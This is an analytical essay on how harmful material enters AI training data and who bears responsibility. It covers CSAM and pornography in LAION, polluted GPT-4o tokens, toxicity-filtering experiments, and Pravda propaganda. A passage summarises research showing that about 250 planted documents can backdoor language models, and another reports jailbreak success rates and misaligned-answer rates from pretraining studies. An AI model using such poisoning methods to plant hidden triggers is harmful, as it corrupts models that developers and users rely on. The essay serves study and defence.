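The first of these announcements, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), explained how LAION had looked for illegal images. CLIP compared each image with a list of words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". If the two closest words were both sexual, the image got the tag "NSFW" (not safe for work). If only one was, the tag was "UNSURE", and otherwise it was "UNLIKELY". Because LAION couldn't guarantee that Common Crawl was free of illegal material, it then dropped any image tagged NSFW or UNSURE that seemed to involve children, judging by the caption or by CLIP.

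LAION also checked the tags by hand on 3,456 samples. Twelve were pornographic, and the tag had flagged four of them. Of the 77 images it flagged, 73 were harmless. Schuhmann concluded that pornography was rare enough, at under 1%, "to make this not an issue". But at the sample's rate of 12 in 3,456, a dataset of 413 million images would contain about 1.4 million pornographic ones.

The low recall also weakened the search for illegal images, because images tagged UNLIKELY were never checked for children. Schuhmann doesn't say how the hand check counted the UNSURE tag, so some of the eight missed images may have been tagged that way, and 12 images are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, LAION already had reason to doubt its filter when it released the data.

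Two months later, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that typing "Asian", "aunty" or "big" into LAION's search page returned pornography. Some of the images they came across showed rape. They also counted 34,516 captions containing "desi", a word for South Asian people, and found a sexual term in the caption or web address of 34.1% of them. LAION had tagged most of those as UNLIKELY. The search results are stronger evidence than the count, which is probably too high because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo".

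LAION cited this audit in the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the paper on the larger dataset, and wrote that the data was "known to have instances of sexually explicit, racist, abusive" content. It said it kept these samples for safety researchers and for people who wanted to curate the data further. It added that putting a model trained on the uncurated data into production would be "neither safe nor responsible".

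By then LAION had a better classifier. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that it gave each image a probability of being unsafe, and that about 3% of the 5.85 billion images scored above 0.5. LAION published the links to these roughly 175 million images, which its own software had rated as probably unsafe, with the scores attached. Beaumont wrote that the tags gave "confidence" that a model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images, but this could only be true for developers who used the tags.

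The scores are based on the image alone, so they don't reflect a racist caption next to a harmless picture. Later audits, including *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), examined the captions. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a comparison published in 2023 found that hateful captions were more common in the English part of LAION-5B than in LAION-400M.

### Thiel's audit and the cleaned version

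Nobody had measured the illegal images before Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He began after a researcher, Alex Champandard, passed on a suspicious entry that he had been unable to get anyone to act on. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described the method:

1. He took the links that LAION's classifier rated most likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched the images, so Stanford didn't have to.
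2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, looked at the matches and weeded out errors.
3. He used LAION's own CLIP data to find images with similar content to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, searched for abuse images that weren't on any list. The likeliest ones also went to the Canadian centre.
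5. He compared exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking every link would have taken 37 years. LAION's labels made the audit practical, because checking only the 3% of links marked as unsafe would take a little over a year.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. Many came from places such as mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, so developers who downloaded the images earlier probably received more. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

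LAION took down the datasets the day a Bloomberg reporter told it about the forthcoming report. It complained, with some justification, that Stanford had known for weeks or months and could have told it first.

If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have found abuse images by comparing the old list of links with the new one. LAION (2024) says that, for Re-LAION-5B, it therefore removed 2,236 suspected links together with about 65 million others, whose images scored above 0.95 and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. A second, "safe" version left out everything that scored above 0.45, or 176 million links.

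LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse images known to its partners, and said that this refuted claims of many thousands. Its own figures don't support such a firm conclusion. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied about 16 million hashes, which matched at most 1,147 links. LAION found the other 1,089 or more only because Thiel had sent it his own list. The hashes missed about half of the suspected images that somebody had already found, presumably in part because LAION used exact hashes, which miss resized copies. Nobody knows how many more images both Thiel and the hash lists missed. On the other hand, many of the 2,236 links are probably dead, and LAION didn't open them to see what they showed.

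### What LAION knew

LAION knew about the pornography. In 2021 it treated the problem as too small to matter, which fits the known route. It later said in the LAION-5B datasheet that it had chosen to keep the material, and gave a purpose, which fits the deliberate route better. Under Miyashita's scheme, stating that purpose moved LAION from an accountability failure to legal liability, although its handling of the material had, if anything, become more careful.

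The evidence suggests that the illegal images, by contrast, entered inadvertently. LAION knew that Common Crawl might contain such images and that its filter might miss some, but nearly everyone who works with web images knows of that general risk. The one specific report in LAION's record concerned a dead link and went unanswered for seven months. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, the website that hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images in it and had found none. The forum posts from April 2023 may have reached LAION, but Axios doesn't say so.

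Known abuse images got into the dataset because LAION's check was poor. Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out all of them if it had consulted a child safety organisation while building the dataset. Such a check would have caught hundreds, but not all, because the partners' lists missed many. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a user called mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had screened one of its filtered datasets. A LAION member replied that LAION didn't have all of NCMEC's hashes and that no filter catches everything. Yet LAION received lists from the British charity and the Canadian centre within about three months of the withdrawal. It had also computed hashes for its images in March 2023, to stop attackers from swapping the images, so from then on it needed only a list to compare the hashes with.

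The pornography and the illegal images were also closely connected. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 on its scale. (It gives 0.95 as the lowest score, but also mentions 92 of Thiel's samples below that.) Removing the pornography in 2022 would also have removed nearly all the illegal images Thiel identified. An investigator should record both that LAION didn't know about the illegal images and that it knowingly kept the part of the data where they were most likely to be.

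### GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI's polluted tokens show how the same item can move from the inadvertent route to the known one. In May 2024, soon after GPT-4o came out, users reported the tokens in the public issue tracker for tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser. These reports are better evidence that OpenAI knew than an academic paper would be, because the tokeniser's maintainers presumably read the tracker.

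According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI then used the same vocabulary for o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, and, by late August 2025, for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS.

GPT-4o's tokens remain inadvertent, but the models that followed within a few months are hard to classify, because OpenAI may have built them on a base model it had trained before the complaint. By August 2025, OpenAI had had 15 months since the complaint to change the tokens. GPT-OSS is the clearest case. OpenAI extended the vocabulary for it, so somebody worked on the list after the complaint and left the gambling slogans in place. From that point the tokens belong to the known route.

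Developers have good reasons to leave a vocabulary unchanged. A model has learned its matrix rows for the old token numbers, so if a new vocabulary assigns those numbers to different strings, the model needs a great deal of further training. The developer must also split all the training text again. Customers who pay by the token see their bills change, and their software may miscount tokens. A shared vocabulary also makes it easier to train a small model to imitate a large one. Adding tokens at the end of the list, as OpenAI did for GPT-OSS, avoids most of these problems because the old numbers still stand for the same strings.

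A model trained from scratch avoids the largest of these drawbacks, since it has to learn every row anyway. An easier repair is to leave a polluted token in the list but delete the rule that merges its parts, so that the tokeniser splits the phrase into shorter tokens. GPT-4-turbo, which splits these phrases, repeated all of them correctly. The developer would have to check that no useful longer token depends on the deleted rule, and test how well an existing model performs with the new split.

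The repair would bring a modest benefit, however, because the 773 polluted tokens make up 0.4% of GPT-OSS's vocabulary and few users type gambling slogans. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. That would still fall under the known route, which is defined by what the developer knew and did, even when the omission is minor.

To check whether this finding holds for a model from 2026, an investigator could decode token 185,946 in its vocabulary. If the token is still the Japanese actress's name, OpenAI has probably kept the old vocabulary. A dated explanation from OpenAI would also help, by showing who made the decision and why.

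### Common Crawl and the developers who rely on it

Common Crawl leaves its users to classify the content it collects. This policy is defensible for an archive, because a page that is useless for one purpose may be essential for another, but it works only if users do the classifying.

Anyone building on Common Crawl in 2021 had specific warnings, several of which Birhane and colleagues collected. One concerned CCAligned, a set of translated text that other researchers had extracted from 68 Common Crawl snapshots. More than 10% of the text was pornographic in 11 languages, and the share reached 24% in the pairing of English with Oromo, an Ethiopian language. A developer who had read this and trained an Oromo model on CCAligned without a filter couldn't call the pornography inadvertent.

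LAION-5B shows how the organizations between a web crawl and a model can each leave responsibility for harmful material to someone else. Common Crawl left the filtering to its users, including LAION, which tagged the pornography and left the filtering to its own users. After the audit, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets contain only links. Hugging Face told 404 Media that the people who upload a dataset are responsible for maintaining it.

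The developers of Stable Diffusion trained the image generator on parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI, which had helped to pay for the dataset, told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI's own models were trained on a "filtered subset". Thiel says that the first models were trained on a broad part of the dataset, including images rated unsafe. Both accounts of the training data could be true if the filter selected for something other than safety, such as image quality.

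All these organisations were right that somebody else could have checked, but LAION-5B stayed online for more than 20 months before LAION checked it against a list of known abuse images.

The first organisation that can reasonably carry out a check should be responsible for it. For illegal images, that was LAION. It took only links and captions from Common Crawl and had to download each picture from its original site to run CLIP, so it could have computed a hash at the same time. For pornography, model developers were as well placed as LAION to do the check, because the scores came with the data and developers only had to choose a cut-off.

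A warning like LAION's doesn't relieve a dataset's publisher of responsibility, because the publisher still knows about the material after telling others. If a company read the datasheet and trained on the full dataset, the pornography entered that company's training data by the known route, however it got into LAION-5B.

Google was more careful with the same data. It trained its first Imagen model on LAION-400M even though it knew the dataset contained harmful material. Its audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google judged the data unfit for public use and never released the model.

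### When the defence holds

Developers who knowingly leave harmful material in usually say that removing it would cost too much. That is a reasonable defence if they have only estimated how much of the corpus is harmful, but a weak one if they have already labelled the individual items. LAION had already paid for the classifier and run it on every image, so excluding the images that scored worst would have cost almost nothing.

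A second defence is that removing harmful material would also remove useful data. LAION later tested this on its own dataset, and its "safe" version omitted 3.044% of the samples. Some of those images were surely harmless, but losing them matters little in a set of more than five billion. The argument is stronger for text in a language with few web pages, or where a filter also removes medical advice and women's names.

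LAION's argument, that safety researchers need the material, justifies keeping a copy but not including the material in the version that everybody downloads. LAION could have published the high-scoring links separately and asked applicants who they were, much as it now does for both versions of Re-LAION-5B.

LAION also argues, with good reason, that open data lets outsiders find mistakes. Thiel agrees that he could audit the data only because LAION had published it, and he suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees. A company that trains on similar images in secret shouldn't look better than LAION because nobody can check. But openness doesn't excuse a publisher for skipping a check it could have run before release.

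The last common defence is that the developer will correct the model afterwards, with post-training or output filters. This can work for a company that runs the only copy on its own servers. If GPT-5 garbles a gambling slogan, OpenAI can fix it for everyone at once. Stability AI told 404 Media that it filters prompts and images on its own service, but anyone could download Stable Diffusion 1.5, run it without those filters and train it further. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were derived from it, many of them adapted to produce explicit images, and told Fortune (2023) that developers had "effectively rushed to market" with many such projects. His report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted that Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. That removal came about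 eight months after the recommendation, and copies people had already downloaded still worked.

Correcting the model afterwards does not solve the problem of child abuse images in a dataset, because everyone who downloads the dataset's images to train a model makes new copies of them.

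## When the material was put in or kept on purpose

Some developers keep toxic text in their training data because they think it improves the model. Some outsiders also act on purpose, publishing material on the web and hoping that models will learn from it, but Miyashita's deliberate route covers only the developers.

One way to tell the deliberate route from the known one is to ask whether the developer would have kept the material even if removing it had taken no effort. LAION's argument about the needs of safety researchers would still be a reason to keep it, but its earlier argument that pornography was too rare to matter would not.

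### Meta's reasons for keeping toxic text

Meta also left toxic data in its pretraining corpus on purpose. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on an open-weight language model, gives three reasons why it "chose not to scrub toxic data". A model trained on hate speech is more useful for detecting it. Heavy filtering can accidentally erase some groups of people from the data. A model already trained on examples of abuse needs fewer examples during safety tuning.

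The second reason has held up fairly well, since Stranisci and Hardmeier later found that several common filters remove women's names more often than men's. The other two reasons depend on experiments described below.

Meta also measured toxicity in the data it kept, and a classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents a score of 0.5 or more. But Meta averaged the scores of each document's lines, which hides short passages of abuse in long pages. The untuned models did no better than their competitors on a test of toxic output, and Meta suspected that the light filtering was part of the reason. It said developers should release products based on Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning.

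A year later Meta had changed its policy. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company removed websites known for adult content, websites ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and others likely to contain unsafe material. It also counted swear words to catch adult sites missing from the blocklists. Meta did not explain the change when it described the data.

### What toxicity filtering costs

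The main early evidence that filtering has drawbacks comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of a public corpus. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those scoring above a cut-off. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. The table compares the results for filtered versions of C4 with those for a model trained on all of it.

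| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing the worst 2% of the corpus caused no loss. The clear losses came from removing a quarter or more, which is far more than the 4% of Common Crawl that Mendu and colleagues found to be toxic.

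Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse simply because they had less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised the score by 1.2%. The toxicity filter also removed a lot of good writing. The documents it rated as highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as the average and scored higher for quality, and in the Pile, the most toxic category was books. A strict cut-off throws out novels with swearing and sex, and losing their long, well-edited prose may hurt the model more than losing the abuse.

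*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a later experiment on very small models, separates the two effects better. It deleted all the toxic sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, and the model became much less biased and slightly less capable. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences instead reduced capability as much but left more of the bias. In that corpus, at least, the loss of capability came from having less text, which a developer can fix by adding other text.

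The case for keeping toxic text is stronger when the model has to recognise abuse, for example to moderate a forum. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic text before testing it. The models pretrained on heavily filtered data still did worst, and those pretrained with the inverse filter did best on every test. But the differences can be small. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2% but recognition of it by only 1.3%.

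### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make the strongest case for including toxic text in pretraining data. They argue that developers should judge a corpus by how the model behaves after post-training, and that a model with a clear concept of toxicity is easier to steer away from it.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent far more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts therefore overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept $i$ as

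$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with some harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages the harmless concept.

They first tested this on a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of these features, their overlap fell towards the average of about 0.8.

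They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus increasing amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the forum's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained each version twice. (The token counts they give, 20.1 to 25.7 billion, imply a top share of only about 22%.) Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly better using internal activations from the 25% version than from the version trained without 4chan text.

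The next table compares the clean model with the 10% version. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Their scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
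|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
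| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model that had read 4chan was much more toxic. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model.

The same steering damages the 4chan model more than the clean one, so the steering results are less impressive than they look. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because the two then have nearly the same loss. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues also used ToxiGen to train the classifiers that locate toxicity in the model, which may have helped on that test.

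The preference training result is more convincing. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers and is closer to what companies do. It worked much better on the 4chan model on both tests, with almost no extra loss. The best share of 4chan data was about 10% for steering and 10% to 15% for preference training. Beyond that the benefit shrank. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

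They also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to break their safeguards. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts, which could easily be chance.

These results come from small models and data from one forum. They also depend on the steering staying on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out, and without it the clean model produces more polite text.

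There may be less unpleasant ways to get the same benefit. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar experiment with stories and articles about how AI systems behave. After identical post-training, a model that had read extra text about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than one trained on the unfiltered corpus, much as Li and colleagues would predict. But a model that had read extra text about well-behaved AI did better still. In one setting it gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Some ways of adding the text about misbehaving AI also made a model lastingly worse. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) instead proposes training a model on toxic Reddit posts so that it learns to understand them without learning to write them.

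### What these results don't justify

The experiments concern offensive language, and a developer can't use them to defend other kinds of harmful material.

Child abuse images are the clearest case. In the United States, possessing them is a crime whatever the purpose, so their possible value for training is irrelevant. There is also no sign that the finding about text carries over to images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that training image generators on more unsafe images led to more unsafe output, and that filtering those images out had a negligible effect on quality. Even later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every version, including by 9.4 percentage points in a model that had trained on no unsafe images.

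A model can recognise an insult and decline to repeat it, but dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, stays in the model's weights even if the model declines to share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports some success in removing weapons information from Anthropic's training data.

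Li and colleagues also added a measured amount of text from a source they chose, so their result does not support a developer who leaves an unknown amount of abuse in a web crawl and later calls it useful.

### Developers who keep prejudice for historical research

Recent reports on general-purpose models, such as *Apertus*, tend to describe filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content, with more specific filters to follow. In 2026, most of the developers who openly defended keeping hateful text were building models meant to represent the past.

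*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents two small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the developers entered a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both models continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study with made-up numbers, which gave the province 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in total. The developers argue that suppressing such output would spoil the models for historians. They released the models with a content statement and terms of use, and advised against using them in any public chatbot without both a filter and a visible explanation.

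*TimeCapsule* (2026) makes a similar argument. In this Victorian model, the word "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while in a modern model it is close to "improvement" and "invention". A historian of empire wants to study that difference, and removing the racism from the corpus would erase it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) doesn't defend offensive output at such length, but it warns that such output may occur and promises guardrails for future public releases.

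These are good examples of the deliberate route. The developers need the material for a stated purpose that a cleaner corpus wouldn't serve, and they warn users or limit how people should use the result. As with LAION, Miyashita's scheme would treat these developers more harshly than a company that knew about similar text and failed to remove it. Judging a deliberate choice by its reason and safeguards would make more sense.

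### How few planted documents it takes

Outsiders can try to influence a model by publishing pages and waiting for a crawler to collect them, although they can't choose its training data. Researchers used to assume that outsiders would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models very hard to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and planted malicious documents in the data. The attack needed roughly the same number of documents, usually quoted as 250, in the largest corpus as in the smallest.

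A developer is very unlikely to come across any of 250 planted documents in a corpus of a billion by chance. People would have to read about 12 million documents at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The result is narrower than many summaries suggest. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue. Changing what a model tells every user about a war is a different task, because the model also learns from all the other text on the subject. The number 250 therefore can't be used to estimate how much propaganda it takes to change a model's answers.

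### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to put harmful material into pretraining data is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

A chatbot can pick up a claim in training or from a web search while answering. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which points to search. But NewsGuard also mentioned web crawlers, and the press took up the training explanation, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

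*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tried to reproduce the finding in April 2025 by putting 13 prompts to four chatbots with web search, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. The chatbots cited Pravda only when asked narrow questions that closely matched its stories, and never when asked about widely debunked claims. The paper concludes that chatbots cite Pravda when reliable outlets haven't covered a topic. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

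Their evidence explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini may have taken its false answers from other websites or its training data, or made them up. The study doesn't show which, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rule out invention.

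The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. Its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gives a count of only 37 articles in the whole archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 can hardly have learned much from 37 articles. Their training data could have included the network's material in other languages or pages collected by the companies' own crawlers, but web search is the likelier explanation for NewsGuard's result.

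For newer models the question is open. DFRLab looked for memorised text by giving the opening of an article to an untuned Llama 3.1 model and checking whether it continued word for word. This couldn't work for Pravda, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The lab tried older material instead:

- The model reproduced an article about Ukrainian "biolabs" from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
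- It reproduced nothing from a fake news site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from the websites of Glassbridge, a pro-China operation. Those pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive holds empty shells. Press releases on the same network loaded normally, and the model had memorised at least one.

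The lab says Pravda's growth in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its own Doppelgänger result is a reason to doubt this, since the lab found no trace of 10,000 archived pages. But a model can absorb a claim without memorising the wording, so the test could miss a real effect. Settling the question would require comparing models trained with and without the Pravda pages.

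Blocking the English site might not be enough either. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. Many developers train on Wikipedia, so Pravda's claims could reach a model through a source they trust.

### Signs of intent

An investigator rarely finds a confession and usually has to infer intent from how the material got there.

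| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for a named source | The developer wanted that source | An automatic procedure set the weights |
| A written reason for keeping the material | The developer chose to keep it | Someone wrote the reason after a complaint |
| The same text on many sites at once | Outsiders coordinated it | News agencies and advertisers also copy text |
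| Huge output with hardly any readers | Somebody wrote it for machines | The target may be search engines |

Extra weight in the training data is good evidence that material was included on purpose only if a person chose the source. Li and colleagues plainly meant to include 4chan. The developers of Olmo 3 used test scores to set the proportion of each topic, so a harmful page could have gained weight without anyone intending it.

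The Pravda network shows several of the signs of deliberate planting by outsiders. An article on Ridl cites findings by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, that the network publishes about three million articles a year, with almost no real visitors and hardly any original writing. The Decoder reports that Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom NewsGuard links to Russian disinformation campaigns, as saying that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". His remark shows that people in these circles have the idea of influencing AI through its training, but he wasn't speaking for the company.

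The network may well be aimed at AI training, but evidence of that intent doesn't show that it has had much effect. Ordinary gambling spammers, by contrast, were presumably after search rankings and customers, yet their slogans ended up in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

### Why the remedies differ

Better detection would not help when a developer keeps toxic text for a reason, because the developer has already found it. It helps to require the developer to state the reason, the source and the amount, and to show by experiment that the material does what it is supposed to do. If the reason is poor, the developer can remove the material from the next corpus. Otherwise, someone still has to decide who should get the model and with what safeguards.

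Developers can't expect an outsider who plants material to explain it or stop, so they have to defend themselves. They can exclude domains known to carry such material, look for sites whose presence in the crawl suddenly grows, and check where copied text first appeared. If a chatbot retrieves propaganda through search, its developer can block the website the same day, but DFRLab argues that once a model has learned it in training, the only real fix is to retrain the model.

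Planted material can also move from the inadvertent route to the known one. A Pravda article in the training data of a 2024 model entered inadvertently. If a developer has read DFRLab's April 2026 audit and still trains on the site without checking it, the planted articles enter by the known route.

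## When people disagree about what is harmful

The deliberate, known and inadvertent routes all apply to material already taken to be harmful. A developer may argue that the material is harmless, or harmful only by someone else's standard. Miyashita's disputed route covers this argument, but it groups together differences of language, culture and law. An investigator should separate these differences because each requires different evidence.

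### Meaning, values and law

People disagree over meaning when the same words are innocent to one reader and insulting or obscene to another. In English "coolie" is an insult to people of Asian descent, but in Hindi it is an ordinary word for a porter. *Speech Detection Task Against Asian Hate* (2022) collected tweets by searching for anti-Asian slurs, and one result was about *Coolie No. 1*, a Hindi comedy film. Someone who knows both languages can usually settle such a case by reading the whole text. But small changes in wording can matter. Zhang and colleagues' notes for their labellers treat the Chinese for "online big banana" as pornographic, but suggest that "big banana" alone is not.

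People with different values can disagree about whether a text is harmful even when they all understand it. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a web page recommending head massages, which could offend readers in cultures where the head is sacred. A survey can show how many people object to the page, but not whether they are right.

Laws can differ even where people agree about both meaning and values. Holocaust denial is a crime that can lead to prison in Germany, but the US Constitution generally protects it, even though a German and an American might find the same page equally vile. The law can also treat similar things differently within one country. Zhang and colleagues' detector labelled "sports lottery" in Qwen's vocabulary as online gambling. Gambling is illegal in mainland China, but the state runs the Sports Lottery as an exception. A lawyer can often settle such a question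 for one country, but the answer may differ in another.

### How often people in different countries disagree

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate or not hate. Each post received labels from five people in each country, and the majority determined that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

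Judging some of the split posts required local knowledge. South Africa was the only country to label a joke about planting trees in Harlem as harmless. Readers can recognise the joke as racist only if they know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Australia was the only country to accept a post containing "pikey", a British slur for Travellers.

Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which the countries disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic. Roughly, ambiguity concerns what a post means and subjectivity concerns values, so misunderstandings were at least as common as differences in values.

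Nationality explains less of the disagreement than the 56.2% figure suggests. Lee and colleagues also formed groups of five annotators at random, regardless of nationality. Two such groups agreed on about 81% of the posts, compared with 78.8% for the average pair of countries. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between individuals, and nationality added only about two percentage points. It added about seven between Singapore and South Africa, but recruitment may account for part of that because the researchers hired Singaporeans through a different platform from everyone else. The two pairs of countries that agreed least both included Singapore.

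*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found a similar pattern. The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 among people from different regions, so coming from the same region made little difference. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose half of the comments for being likely to divide people. Shared moral values did not reliably increase agreement either. When the researchers sorted people into six groups using a questionnaire about morality, agreement was 0.18 in one group, higher than in any region, but only 0.07 in another.

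Comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. One comment asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Annotators in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions found it offensive overall, while those in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China did not. The split does not simply separate religious countries from secular ones. It may also be unstable, because as few as three people per region rated each comment, so one person could change a region's verdict.

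Even people in the same country often disagree about what is harmful, and this affects how well filters work. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) uses 10,753 tweets, each labeled by five Americans. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is about 0.91 on tweets where all five agreed, but only about 0.62 where they split three to two. A filter can therefore score well overall and still do badly on the most disputed material.

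A developer who attributes a dispute to culture should show that opinions divide along cultural lines. If a panel in the developer's own country is as divided as panels abroad, culture is a poor explanation.

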